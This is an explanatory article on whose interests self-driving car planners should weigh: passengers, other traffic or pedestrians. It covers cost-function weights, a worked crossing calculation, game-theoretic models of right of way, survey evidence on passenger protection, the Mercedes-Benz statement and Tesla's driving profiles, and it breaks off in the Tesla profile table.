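# Whom a self-driving car should serve: passengers, traffic or pedestrians

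## What a driving objective is and how it favours one party

A self-driving car, or autonomous vehicle, drives without a human driver or supervisor. Cameras, radar and laser scanners detect its surroundings, and software decides many times a second whether the car keeps going, slows, moves over or stops. The software chooses between possible movements using a measure of which are better or worse, called the driving objective. Engineers either write this measure themselves or have the software learn it from recorded driving.

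Human drivers have priorities too, but nobody can look them up and they vary from one driver to the next, whereas a driving objective is identical in every car that runs the same software. It also affects people who never chose it, such as pedestrians at the kerb or drivers stuck behind the car. People disagree about whose time and safety the objective should count, and how heavily. The disagreement is mostly about ethics and law, with some game theory, but it is hard to follow without knowing how an objective determines the car's movements.

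### From prediction to movement

The planner is the part of the software that compares possible movements and picks one. It starts work once other parts of the software have located the car and everything around it, and a common design runs like this:

1. Predict what each nearby road user (anyone on or crossing the road, on foot or on wheels) will do over the next few seconds.
2. Generate candidate movements for the car: brake gently, hold speed, drift left, and many variations.
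3. Score each candidate with a cost function, a formula that adds up terms such as delay and risk, lower being better.
4. Take the cheapest candidate, carry out only its first step, and start again.

*Robust Global-Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors* (2026) uses a simple version of this loop as a baseline. The baseline simulates each candidate path a short way ahead, rejects or heavily penalises any that comes too close to an obstacle, and executes the first step of the best-scoring path left. It repeats this 30 times a second, or 108,000 times an hour.

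Other people are hard to predict, so some planners use more than one forecast. The planner in *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) generates several possible futures for the surrounding traffic, assigns each a probability, and looks for a movement that keeps the weighted penalties for discomfort, inefficiency and danger low across all of them.

For the question of whom the car serves, the scoring step matters most. Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora (2026), in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, give a typical cost function in full. With plainer labels, it comes to this:

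$$\text{cost} = w_1 \times \text{path} + w_2 \times \text{speed} + w_3 \times \text{steering} + \text{effort} + \text{risk}$$

The terms penalise, in order, straying from the planned path, departing from the desired speed, sharp steering angles, jerky acceleration and steering, and the chance of hitting somebody. Each w is a weight, a number that sets how much one term counts against the others; the effort and risk terms have weights of their own inside them. The risk term has two parts: a modest charge proportional to the probability of a collision, and a very large penalty once that probability passes a threshold of 5 per cent. (Strictly, this planner does not take the single cheapest candidate. It blends the candidates, and the cheap ones dominate the blend.)

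A higher weight on speed makes the car return to its desired pace more aggressively, and a higher weight on collision risk makes it more cautious. The speed term penalises delays to the car, but the cost function has no term for delays to the pedestrian at the kerb or the drivers behind, which is the same as giving their delays a weight of zero. The risk term covers everyone nearby, but it counts only the probability of contact, so scraping a bumper and running over a cyclist add the same amount if they are equally likely. These are ordinary engineering terms, and presumably nobody meant to slight cyclists.

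The Delft system is designed to let passengers adjust its weights in plain speech. A passenger says "Please be quick" or "I am feeling dizzy", a language model turns the request into new weights on a ten-point scale, and the passenger approves a plain description of the change before it takes effect. Pedestrians have no way to make such requests. Because the system divides each of its six adjustable weights by the average of all six, raising one reduces the effect of the others. Suppose all six are set to 5 and a request for speed raises only the speed weight, to 10. The average rises to 5.83, and the effective weight on collision risk falls by a seventh, even though its setting has not changed. The system still applies the same large penalty to risks above 5 per cent, but it now penalises smaller risks less.

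Engineers more often tune the weights by trial before release and then keep them fixed, and the weights they choose can be wrong. Some newer planners learn the costs from data, as in *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026), but they still score candidate movements and choose by the score. Imitating expert drivers doesn't settle what the costs should be either. In one of the paper's comparisons, the selection rule that kept closer to the expert driver's recorded path also had the higher collision rate.

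### Pulling out, waiting, passing

For a long time, the public argument about self-driving cars focused on crash dilemmas, such as a car that must hit either a group of schoolchildren or a wall. Philosophers call these trolley problems, after a thought experiment about a runaway tram. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, warned that they could crowd out every other ethical question about these cars, and proposed looking at how a car handles everyday risk instead. He was right to put everyday risk first, because crash dilemmas are rare. They require a collision that the car cannot avoid and enough control to choose the victim, but a car with that much control can usually brake.

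The weights, by contrast, affect every trip. They determine how big a gap the car needs before it pulls out of a side road, and how long it waits for someone hesitating at a crossing. When the car passes a cyclist, a cost function like the one above has a path term that keeps it near the middle of its lane, a speed term that penalises staying behind at the cyclist's pace, and a risk term that pushes it wide. The balance between the three determines how much room the cyclist gets, so the code need not specify a passing distance.

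In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 experts on automated driving about a car taking a passenger to an important meeting. The car comes up behind a cyclist going half its speed on a road with solid double yellow lines, and the opposite lane is empty. It can stay behind the cyclist and make the passenger late, or overtake and break a traffic rule to save time. The experts consistently put safety first, but one pointed out that a car required to avoid all risk might not move at all, and another that needless stopping and yielding disrupts the surrounding traffic.

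Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher who worked with car engineers at Stanford, made a similar point in 2018 in Smithsonian magazine's *The Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day*. Any car moving faster than walking pace cannot stop for a child who runs out at the last second, but nobody would accept cars that slow. Every car on the road therefore strikes some balance between other people's safety and its passengers' time, and the engineers have to choose that balance.

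Whose risk a planner counts can matter as much as how much weight it gives to risk. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) simulated a car at a T-junction. The car turned ahead of an approaching vehicle when its planner counted only the car's own risk, but stopped when the planner also counted the other vehicle's risk.

### Who has a stake

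In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal asked engineers and academics what self-driving cars should aim for. Melissa Cefkin, an anthropologist who has worked with Nissan and Waymo, told Berk (2024), in *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?*, that decisions about speed and route become ethical "when you think about whose interests are you serving". The candidates are these:

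- The passenger, who wants to arrive soon, unhurt and not carsick.
- The operator, meaning the company that runs a fleet of robotaxis. Faster trips are more trips and more profit, though a serious crash can cost it dearly.
- Other drivers and their passengers, whom a hesitant car holds up and a pushy one endangers.
- Pedestrians and cyclists, who also lose time to cars and who come off much the worse in any collision with one.
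- The public, which lives with the congestion and the exhaust and, through lawmakers, sets the rules.

The operator, the firm that owns the cars, is easy to overlook, though it may well influence the weights. Suryana and colleagues grouped their experts' reasons by party, with labels for occupants, road users, designers, lawmakers and the public, but none for the operator. Sam Abuelsamid, an industry analyst, told Berk that companies could decide to have their cars favour others in the same fleet; no regulation addressed this at the time.

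The article's best-known remark comes from Shai Shalev-Shwartz, chief technology officer of Mobileye, which supplies driving software to many carmakers. He said the trade-off between speed and safety is "the one thing that really affects 99% of the moral questions" about these vehicles. Depending on how the parameters are set, a car can be reckless or timid, and Mobileye can tune a sports car to drive more aggressively than a minivan. The percentage is a figure of speech, but the remark seems about right as a description of what engineers adjust. It makes the matter sound simpler than it is, though, because the people who gain speed are often not the ones who lose safety. A passenger alone on an empty road who accepts more danger to get home sooner bears that risk herself. At a crossing, the people in the cars save time while the danger falls on the pedestrian.

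### One crossing, in seconds

Suppose a car with one passenger approaches an unmarked crossing where a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb. Three more cars are behind it, each carrying one person. If the first car yields, each of the four people in the cars loses 6 seconds. If it doesn't, the pedestrian loses 8 seconds and has a small probability, p, of being killed, because she might misjudge the car and step out. These numbers are made up but plausible.

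To combine seconds of travel time and deaths in one total, a planner needs an exchange rate between them. Governments already have one, which the US Department of Transportation (USDOT) uses to judge whether a new road or bridge is worth the money. USDOT's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) values an hour of a traveller's time at 21.80 dollars and preventing a death at 13.7 million, both in 2024 dollars. At those values, preventing one death is worth as much as saving about 628,000 hours of travel time, which is 2.26 billion seconds, or some 72 years.

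Yielding therefore costs 24 seconds in all, and going costs 8 seconds plus 2.26 billion times p.

| Whose costs count | Cost of yielding | Cost of going | The car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own passenger | 6 s | 0 | goes |
| Everyone in the four cars | 24 s | 0 | goes |
| The pedestrian | 0 | 8 s plus the risk | yields |
| All five people, p = 1 in 100 million | 24 s | 31 s | yields |
| All five people, p = 1 in a billion | 24 s | 10 s | goes |

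Rows with the same value of p have the same road, car and prediction, but the car's movement still depends on who is counted in the sum. Counting everybody protects the pedestrian only while p is above about 1 in 140 million, and this threshold rises with each extra car in the queue. With nobody behind the car, yielding adds 6 seconds to the sum and going adds at least 8, so the car stops even if there is no danger.

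Details that look like bookkeeping turn out to matter a good deal:

- Under the guidance for grant applicants from USDOT (2024), time spent walking or waiting counts double. The pedestrian's 8 seconds become 16, and the break-even risk falls by half, to about 1 in 280 million.
- The department's worked example puts 1.52 people in the average vehicle. With that many in each of the four cars, yielding costs 36 seconds, and the car now goes even at 1 in 100 million.
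- A comparison by Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, lists a federal rate of 28.20 dollars an hour for personal trips between cities. If all four drivers are on long journeys, their 24 seconds are worth 31 ordinary ones, and at 1 in 100 million the result is practically a tie.

An objective that adds up money values will make a pedestrian's priority depend on whether the drivers are going to the shops or to the next city, which is a strange basis for it, unless someone corrects for this.

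The calculation counts deaths and ignores injuries, but injuries would be easy to add because the government has prices for them too, and including them would favour yielding. The probability is a worse problem. The answer depends on distinguishing 1 in 100 million from 1 in a billion, while the threshold in the Delft planner is 1 in 20, though that is for any collision and not just a fatal one. A planner that estimated p by simulating possible futures and counting deaths would need about a hundred million simulations to expect to see even one. In practice, then, the engineers' choice of safety margin, rather than a measured risk, will decide the answer.

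Other omissions are more fundamental, and people who agree on every number can still disagree about them. The value of a death in USDOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is meant for weighing regulations and investments, where the public that pays is broadly the public that becomes safer. At the crossing, the pedestrian bears the risk while four other people save time. Over a billion such crossings, each with a 1 in a billion risk of death, going saves about 500 years of waiting on balance and kills one person on average. Someone who accepts the sum sees 500 years gained for a loss counted as 72, while someone who rejects it sees a death in exchange for six-second delays that nobody would have remembered by evening. Himmelreich had this scale in mind when he wrote that "Algorithms become policy," since a billion crossings is a lot for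 one driver but not for software in millions of cars.

The sum also has no term for right of way, the rule or custom that decides which of two road users should go first. If the pedestrian had right of way, making her wait denies her that right as well as 8 seconds. The sum also uses a fixed chance that she will step out, but real pedestrians watch the car and respond to it. If she expects it to stop, she may already be in the road, and if she expects it to keep going, she will hang back. The 6 seconds, the 8 seconds and p therefore all depend on what she believes the car will do.

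## Right of way as a game between two road users

The pedestrian at the kerb tries to guess what the car will do while the car's planner tries to predict what she will do. Game theory is the mathematics of such situations, in which each side's best choice depends on the other's. In its simplest models of traffic, two players reach the same patch of road at the same time. Each chooses whether to go or yield, simultaneously and without communicating.

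### Chicken and Leader

Two games fit this description. *“Game over” for autonomous shuttles in mixed traffic?* (Bjørnskau, Aasvik and colleagues, 2023) shows both as tables for two drivers at an intersection. Each cell gives driver 1's payoff, then driver 2's, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Leader | Driver 2 goes | Driver 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 goes** | 1, 1 | 4, 3 |
| **Driver 1 yields** | 3, 4 | 2, 2 |

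| Chicken | Driver 2 goes | Driver 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 goes** | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| **Driver 1 yields** | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

In both Chicken and Leader, a driver most wants to go while the other yields, and least wants both to go, because then they crash. The games differ only in how a driver ranks a stand-off, where both yield, against yielding alone. In Chicken, which people associate with the car duel in *Rebel Without a Cause*, a driver prefers the stand-off. In Leader, a driver would rather let the other through than have nobody move.

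Bjørnskau and colleagues think that most road users probably have Leader preferences, because after a stand-off both drivers still want to cross and need time to sort out who goes first. They base this on judgement rather than measurement. Others, including the urban planner Adam Millard-Ball, have instead used Chicken to model pedestrians meeting self-driving cars.

Which game applies seems to depend on how long both sides pause in a stand-off. Suppose letting the other side go first delays a road user by 5 seconds, and after a stand-off each side is equally likely to go first. A stand-off then delays each side by the pause plus 2.5 seconds on average. With a half-second pause, the delay is 3 seconds, less than the 5 seconds from yielding alone, so the game is Chicken. If the pause is longer than 2.5 seconds, the game is Leader. Human drivers can shorten the pause with a nod or a wave. Bjørnskau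 and colleagues note that self-driving cars normally miss such cues and don't reveal their own intentions as people do, so meetings with them may well be Leader more often.

### When both sides choose at random

A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither driver would gain by changing only their own. Each game has two obvious equilibria, in which one driver goes and the other yields. The driver who yields would prefer to swap roles, but if they went and the other driver didn't yield, they would crash. In a third equilibrium, both drivers choose at random, and finding it takes a little algebra.

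Count costs in seconds. Going while the other side yields costs nothing, yielding while the other goes costs T, a stand-off costs B, and a crash costs C, which is much larger than T. If the other side goes with probability q, then:

$$\text{cost of going} = qC \qquad\qquad \text{cost of yielding} = qT + (1-q)B$$

A player has a reason to leave the choice to chance only if the two costs are equal, since otherwise the cheaper option is better every time. Setting them equal and solving for q gives:

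$$q = \frac{B}{C - T + B}$$

If the players are alike, both go with this probability. With T = 5 and B = 3, the results are:

| Cost of a crash | Each side goes | They crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 seconds (17 minutes) | 1 time in 333 | 1 meeting in 111,000 |
| 1,000,000 seconds (11.6 days) | 1 time in 333,333 | 1 meeting in 111 billion |

Making a crash a thousand times worse makes each side go a thousand times less often, and crashes become a million times rarer.

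Real junctions don't work like this, since even in the first row 99.4 per cent of meetings end in a stand-off. Other payoffs make collisions unrealistically common instead. In one of the games in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018), a cyclist scores 20 for riding across in front of a human driver who stops, and minus 500 for being hit. At the random equilibrium, the cyclist rides out in 14 meetings out of 221 and the driver keeps going in 7 out of 261, so they collide about once every 590 meetings. Michieli and Badia say that the exact values depend on the payoffs they chose, and they were more interested in how collisions fall as self-driving cars replace human drivers.

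The formula is more useful as a threshold. A road user does better to yield if they think the probability that the other will go is above q, and to go if they think it is below q. When a crash counts as a loss of 1,000 seconds, q is only 0.3 per cent, so even a faint sign that the other driver means to go makes yielding the better choice. Yielding then gives the other driver more reason to go next time. Random play is therefore unstable, and any visible difference between the two sides can lead them to an equilibrium where one side regularly goes first.

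### When one side has more to lose

Now suppose the players are a driver and a pedestrian. T and B are still 5 and 3 seconds for both, but a crash is equivalent to losing 1,000 seconds for the driver and 1,000,000 for the pedestrian. At the random equilibrium, the pedestrian goes once in 333 meetings and the driver once in 333,333, although most people would expect the pedestrian to be the one who waits.

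This is because the equation for q sets one player's behaviour to balance the other's payoffs. The driver is willing to randomise only if the pedestrian goes just often enough to make his two options equally good, so his payoffs determine how often she goes, and hers determine how often he goes. If the driver came to fear a crash as much as the pedestrian does, he would go just as often as before, but she would step out a thousand times less often.

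Most people who worry about cautious self-driving cars expect pedestrians to step out in front of a car more often if its engineers put a higher weight on collisions. The formula implies the opposite, but the people who worry have the better argument. If the car nearly always stops, the pedestrian's best response is to go, and the two no longer play the random equilibrium that the formula describes.

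Behaviour on real roads does not much resemble the formula either. In *Yielding Behaviour and Interaction at Bicycle Crossings*, Jonsson, Hydén and Svensson found that some drivers ignore the yielding rules, and they presume that these drivers rely on their larger mass and better protection. This matches the ordinary intuition that the side with less to lose pushes ahead.

In *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings*, Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023) directly tested the random equilibrium. They connected a driving simulator at the University of Leeds to a room with a street projected onto its walls and floor, so that a driver and a pedestrian could meet on the same virtual road. Thirty-two pairs each completed 40 trials, some at zebra crossings and some at unmarked ones, and the researchers asked everyone to imagine being late for an important meeting. They then compared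 several models' predictions of who would cross first.

For unmarked crossings, Kalantari and colleagues got their worst predictions when they solved a payoff table for the random equilibrium, and their best when they applied a model of deliberation to the same table. In that model, each side gradually forms a preference while guessing at the other's. A statistical formula with no game in it came second, using only the type of crossing, the car's arrival time and how long the pedestrian had waited. The researchers think the equilibrium predicted poorly partly because the method takes only the opponent's payoffs into account.

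They conclude that road users do not behave in line with the Nash equilibrium, the technical name for the kind of equilibrium used here. That conclusion is broader than the test supports, because the test covered only the random equilibrium. At the zebra crossings, nine of the 32 pedestrians went first in every trial, however close the car was, as would happen in an equilibrium with a settled order.

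### How a custom or a rule settles who goes

If both sides would accept either order, they need a way to know which one to expect, and one player can force the matter. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a player can gain by visibly giving up the freedom to back down, because the other side then has to adapt. Bjørnskau and colleagues cite a mild example from the sociologist Erving Goffman, in which a driver avoids catching another driver's eye so as not to be asked to let them pull out. Economists at ISET Policy Institute describe a blunter one in Tbilisi, where it makes sense for a driver to speed up on seeing a group of pedestrians about to step onto a zebra crossing. This makes the threat not to yield credible, so the pedestrians stay on the pavement. The danger is that both sides may commit themselves at the same moment.

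Road users can avoid this race by following a custom. Robert Sugden, another economist, studied the Leader game under the name "Crossroads" and argued that a convention about who goes first can develop without anyone designing it. It only needs a difference that both sides can see, such as who is coming from the right or who is on the busier road. If slightly more people yield to traffic from the right than from the left, everyone else does better by copying them. Such conventions can also override the law. Bjørnskau and colleagues cite earlier work in which a difference in traffic volume between two roads led people to yield in ways that contradicted the formal rules.

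Whether everyone benefits from a convention depends on which game they are playing. With the Chicken numbers above, each side loses about 3 seconds per meeting under random play. Under a convention, one side loses 5 seconds and the other loses none, so people who always have to yield would be better off without it. If B is 8 seconds instead, the game becomes Leader and each side loses about 8 seconds under random play. Even the people who always yield then save about 3 seconds with a convention. The same holds for any Leader game in which a crash is worse than yielding. Pedestrians can therefore have reason to follow a rule that always puts cars first, while still having every reason to want the opposite rule.

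A traffic light does better than a fixed order because it gives the two sides a shared signal for taking turns. A driver who sees red knows that the cross traffic sees green and will go, so stopping means a 5-second wait and going means a crash. A driver who sees green expects the others to stop and gains nothing by waiting. Neither side benefits from disobeying, even with no police around, and game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. Over many meetings, each side loses 2.5 seconds on average. The equilibrium weakens when the signal is ambiguous. As a light turns yellow, a driver has to guess whether the car in front will stop. Bjørnskau and colleagues name this as a key risk for self-driving cars, which stop unexpectedly and get hit from behind.

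Road markings can also help settle who goes first. In the Leeds experiment, pedestrians went first far more readily where there was a zebra crossing, even with the same pairs and instructions. The researchers had reminded drivers that pedestrians have priority there, which probably made the effect stronger than it would be on the street. *Yield Decisions And Perceived Right Of Way At Junctions* (2026) cites Australian evidence that a zebra crossing at a junction helps to make clear who has priority. But in Tbilisi, drivers customarily go first at similar crossings, and the economists there regard that custom as stable too, because neither side gains by breaking it alone.

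Written law does not guarantee an order either. Zhang, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicles, Pedestrians, and E-bikes*, analysed 503 meetings filmed at three crossroads in Ningbo, China, where turning traffic cuts across people going straight on:

| Who turns, who goes straight | Turning side yields | Straight-going side crosses | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, pedestrian | 65% | 78% | 3.2 s |
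| Car, e-bike | 47% | 64% | 2.4 s |
| E-bike, pedestrian | 33% | 52% | 2.5 s |

The gap is the time between one road user leaving the shared patch of road and the other reaching it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers and pedestrians have reached an understanding that drivers tend to yield and pedestrians tend to cross, but that neither group has such an understanding with e-bike riders. Chinese law requires cars to yield to e-bikes, but drivers did so less than half the time. The e-bike and pedestrian row covers only 60 meetings, so its percentages are rough.

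Lawmakers can also change the payoffs. Michieli and Badia add a fine of 15 points for crossing out of turn to a game between a cyclist and a self-driving car. Only one equilibrium survives, in which the cyclist yields and the car goes. The fine cuts the value of riding in front of a car that stops from 20 to 5, but the new table also raises the value of waiting for a car that stops from 3 to 15. Without that increase, riding across would still be worth more than waiting, and the equilibrium in which the car yields would survive. On the original numbers, the fine would have to be more than 17 to remove that equilibrium, and the model assumes that every offender pays it. In effect, Michieli and Badia assume that cyclists would value obeying the new rule for its own sake, which may be true.

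### The Zebra Crossing Game

In 2017 Torkel Bjørnskau published a case in which road users had settled who goes first in a way the law did not prescribe. Cyclists in Norway may ride on the pavement, and they often reach the road at a zebra crossing. Drivers there must yield to pedestrians, including cyclists who get off and walk, but a cyclist who rides across must yield to drivers. By law, then, either the cyclist waits and the driver goes, or the cyclist walks and the driver waits.

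Bjørnskau ranked the six possible outcomes from 6 (best) to 1 (worst). The table below lists the cyclist's payoff first. It follows University of Toronto Scarborough's *Why did the Cyclist Cross the Road?*, a student's summary of the paper.

| | Driver goes | Driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Cyclist yields** | 4, 6 | 3, 3 |
| **Cyclist rides** | 1, 2 | 6, 5 |
| **Cyclist walks** | 2, 1 | 5, 4 |

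The cyclist walking while the driver yields is not an equilibrium, because the cyclist does better to ride once the driver is waiting. The driver prefers this too, presumably because a bicycle clears the crossing sooner. The other lawful outcome, in which the cyclist waits and the driver goes, is an equilibrium when both choose at once. But if the cyclist moves first and is already riding across, the driver can either stop, for a payoff of 5, or cause a collision, for a payoff of 2. The driver's threat to keep going is therefore not credible, and a cyclist who works this out will ride. Schelling's point about commitment applies here, because the cyclist commits by riding first.

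Bjørnskau then observed three zebra crossings. At all of them, most drivers yielded to cyclists who rode across. According to the student's summary, he had predicted this in 2001, which would make it a more impressive result than fitting a model afterwards. Yielding was much less common at one of the three, a busy urban crossing where cyclists were already moving slowly among pedestrians. Bjørnskau's explanation is that cyclists there lose little by getting off to walk, so they have less reason to ride.

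Drivers might also stop for cyclists because they believe the cyclist has priority, without any strategic reasoning. TØI, the Norwegian Institute of Transport Economics, where Bjørnskau works, interviewed about 600 road users and found that a high proportion did not know that cyclists should yield when they cross an ordinary road from a bicycle path. The two explanations are hard to separate because people also learn the rules by watching what others do. If cyclists began by pushing ahead and drivers got used to stopping, people could come to believe that the law gives cyclists priority.

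Under either explanation, a self-driving car that assumed cyclists would follow the written rule would keep driving where cyclists expect it to stop.

### What planners do with these games

Lin and Tian (2025), in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, survey planners built on such models. For intersections without traffic lights, an influential early method treats two approaching cars as players in Chicken, and later work makes the players more realistic. One planner estimates whether the other driver is aggressive or cautious, then computes a random equilibrium for the crossing order. Another switches between competing and cooperating as the situation changes. Some use level-k reasoning, in which a level-0 driver follows a fixed habit, a level-1 driver picks the best reply to a level-0 driver, and so on. Lin and Tian say human drivers seldom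 go beyond level 2 or 3.

Several planners choose between equilibria by having one vehicle move first and the rest respond, which game theorists call a Stackelberg game. In one comparison at roundabouts, the first move went to whichever car arrived first. Individual vehicles fared much better than when they all chose simultaneously, because they avoided deadlock and needless waiting. Other designs are less neutral, such as a planner for merging into dense traffic that always gives the self-driving car the first move and makes the car on the main road respond. In both Chicken and Leader, whoever moves first gets to go, so engineers who assign that role to their own car give it priority, even if they write no right-of-way rule into the code.

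Lin and Tian report high success rates at complex intersections, but they tested in simulation. A simulated driver who reasons as the planner expects is easier to interact with than the pedestrians in the Leeds experiment. Three of those 32 pedestrians never went first at an unmarked crossing, while others went first in front of cars that were only a few seconds away.

### What two players leave out

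The tables treat a meeting as a single decision, but real road users adjust as they go, creeping forward, hesitating and looking at each other. When TØI studied redesigned streets in Oslo, many people misunderstood who had right of way on the new continuous footways, yet video showed few actual conflicts and much negotiation. Kalantari and colleagues list the single decision among their model's simplifications and say the next step is to study several pedestrians meeting several vehicles. In Ningbo, pedestrians in larger groups were more inclined to cross in front of a turning car, but a two-player model has to count the whole group as one player.

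The standard tables also assume that the players will not meet again, which is doubtful when one of them is a self-driving car whose habits everyone can learn. And they assume that neither player cares what happens to the other, though most people probably do.

The tables leave out the drivers waiting behind the first car. With a human driver, T is how much he minds waiting. With a self-driving car, T, B and C follow from the weights, so T covers the delay to the queue only if the engineers include it.

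## The case for serving the passenger

In Chicken and Leader, each player pursues only their own payoff. A self-driving car would play this way for its passenger if its planner counted her delay, her fear of a crash and her dislike of hard braking as its own payoffs. Many people think it should, and they usually compare the car to a taxi. Someone who hires a taxi expects the driver to get her to the station on time and without making her ill. She would be annoyed if he let in every merging car while the meter ran, even if the other drivers were grateful.

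Hired helpers often favor the person they work for. A lawyer argues for her client and leaves the opposing case to the other lawyer, and most people find that acceptable. On this view, a self-driving car can likewise serve its passenger, since pedestrians look after themselves and other cars look after their own passengers, and nobody needs a planner that adds up everyone's interests.

The other, more practical argument is that people will not buy or ride in a car that might work against them. If self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, slow adoption means more deaths. Someone can accept this argument without thinking that passengers matter more than anyone else, because favouring them may be necessary to get worse drivers off the road.

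### What people approve of and what they would buy

The best-known evidence for the practical argument comes from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), published in *Science* in 2016. It reports six online surveys of US residents, conducted between June and November 2015. The surveys centered on a crash in which the car must kill either its own passenger or several pedestrians.

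| Survey | People | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 2 | 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save between 1 and 100 pedestrians? | 23% approval for one pedestrian, rising with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy a car that would sacrifice you and a relative, or one that would protect you both? | 19 and 50 out of 100 |
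| 4 | 267 | How many of 100 points do you give a car that kills its passenger to save ten? | 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars, 33 for buying it |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce such sacrifices? | Average agreement below 50 out of 100 in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | How likely are you to buy a car if the government requires such sacrifices, or if it doesn't? | 21 and 59 out of 100 |

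The 76 per cent is a share of respondents, but the buying figures are medians on a scale of likelihood (or, in the fourth survey, of points), so they do not show what percentage of people would buy either car. Respondents showed modest enthusiasm for both cars, and even the one that always protected its passengers scored only 50.

Bonnefon and colleagues call the pattern a social dilemma. Each person would like everyone else's car to minimise deaths and their own car to protect them, so if both kinds are on sale, few people will choose the kind that minimises deaths. The usual remedy is a law that binds everybody. But the respondents disliked the idea of such a law and said it would put them off buying a self-driving car, so Bonnefon and colleagues warn that it might cause more deaths by delaying the adoption of these cars than it would prevent in crashes.

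The warning is right if the delay would lose more lives than the rule would save. Suppose human drivers kill 10,000 people a year in a country, and self-driving cars would save 5,000 of them. A rule that sacrifices passengers would save only another five a year, because such dilemmas are rare, but it would delay the cars by a year. The rule would take about a thousand years to make up for the 5,000 lives lost during the delay.

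The calculation is different for everyday driving. Suppose that cars tuned to favour their passengers, by driving a bit faster and more aggressively, would save 4,500 lives a year, and more considerate cars would save 5,000. If the considerate cars arrive a year later, their total will catch up ten years after the first cars arrive and stay ahead from then on. The argument from delay is therefore a much stronger reason to let a car protect its passenger in a freak accident than to let it hurry her through town every day.

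### How far to trust the surveys

Bonnefon and colleagues say that the gap in the last survey reflects opinion at the very start of a public issue and may not persist. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) notes that in the third survey, people who imagined riding alone slightly preferred to buy the car that minimised casualties, while those who imagined riding with others preferred the protective car. At least some of the apparent selfishness may therefore be concern for a child or a spouse. That motive is easier to sympathise with, but the car would be just as dangerous for people outside it. The paper also points out that a full car would rarely have to choose between protecting its passengers and minimising casualties, since four passengers outnumber any group of three pedestrians or fewer.

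*What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) cautions more generally against drawing early conclusions from public surveys, because they may not reflect the real situation. This seems fair, since someone paid 25 cents to answer a hypothetical question is not deciding which car to buy.

Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, instead had people make the choice while driving a virtual car, including one condition in which they could sacrifice themselves. Participants generally spared the greater number, and the other factors tested had limited influence. This fits the moral approval in the surveys better than the reluctance to buy, but it doesn't refute that reluctance. Nobody dies in a simulator, and choosing to sacrifice yourself is different from buying a car that would sacrifice you.

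As of late 2026, Tesla's robotaxis carry customers in eight cities, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). These passengers presumably book rides without knowing whom the car would save in a dilemma, so that uncertainty has not kept everyone away. This doesn't show how they would react if a company announced that its cars sacrifice passengers, and no company has an obvious reason to find out.

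### The Mercedes-Benz statement

In October 2016, Mercedes-Benz appeared to announce that its future self-driving cars would put passengers first. The magazine Car and Driver quoted Christoph von Hugo, who managed the company's driver assistance and safety systems, on what the cars would do if only one life could be saved: "Save the one in the car." Morris (2016), in *Mercedes-Benz’s Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*, noted that the policy would probably appeal to buyers, given the survey results in Science.

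Von Hugo's reason, however, was uncertainty rather than loyalty to customers. He said the car could be sacrificed to spare some people, but nobody would know what happened to them afterwards, so "you save the ones you know you can save." This argument is somewhat persuasive for a chaotic crash, where swerving away from one person may mean hitting another.

But uncertainty can also favour the people outside. A passenger has a seat belt, airbags and a metal shell around her, so she may well survive a crash that would kill someone on foot. Bonnefon and colleagues raise a similar case, in which a car could avoid a motorcyclist by swerving into a wall, and its passenger is more likely to survive than the motorcyclist. Under von Hugo's rule, the car should save whoever it can save with the most certainty. In some crashes that is the pedestrian, because the car can save her by not driving into her.

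The company soon withdrew the statement. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* reproduces the correction in full. Daimler, the parent company, said that the magazine had misquoted von Hugo and that it had never decided in favour of occupants. It added that no programmer or machine has the right to judge the worth of a person's life, and that German law does not permit favouring one person over another. When Jalopnik asked Car and Driver about the quotation, the magazine had not yet heard of any complaint.

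Daimler also said its engineers were working to prevent such dilemmas altogether with a driving strategy that avoids risk. That is sensible, but somebody still has to decide how much longer the passenger's trip should take to reduce risk.

### Driving styles that owners can choose

Tesla lets its customers make part of that decision. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes by itself, but a person behind the wheel must watch the road and remains the legal driver, so a car running it is not strictly an autonomous vehicle. FSD is still the clearest case of a company selling software that adjusts how a car drives around other people to suit the person inside.

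An early version offered three styles, called Chill, Average and Assertive. InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes* reported that the last two allowed the car to roll through stops without halting, which is illegal. In October 2025 Tesla added a slower profile called Sloth and a faster one called Mad Max, making five. The owner's manual, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, describes them like this:

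| Profile | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Sloth (the default) | Drives under the speed limit |
| Chill | Keeps to slower lanes and makes few lane changes |
| Standard | Drives at normal speed and matches the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Drives faster and changes lanes more often |
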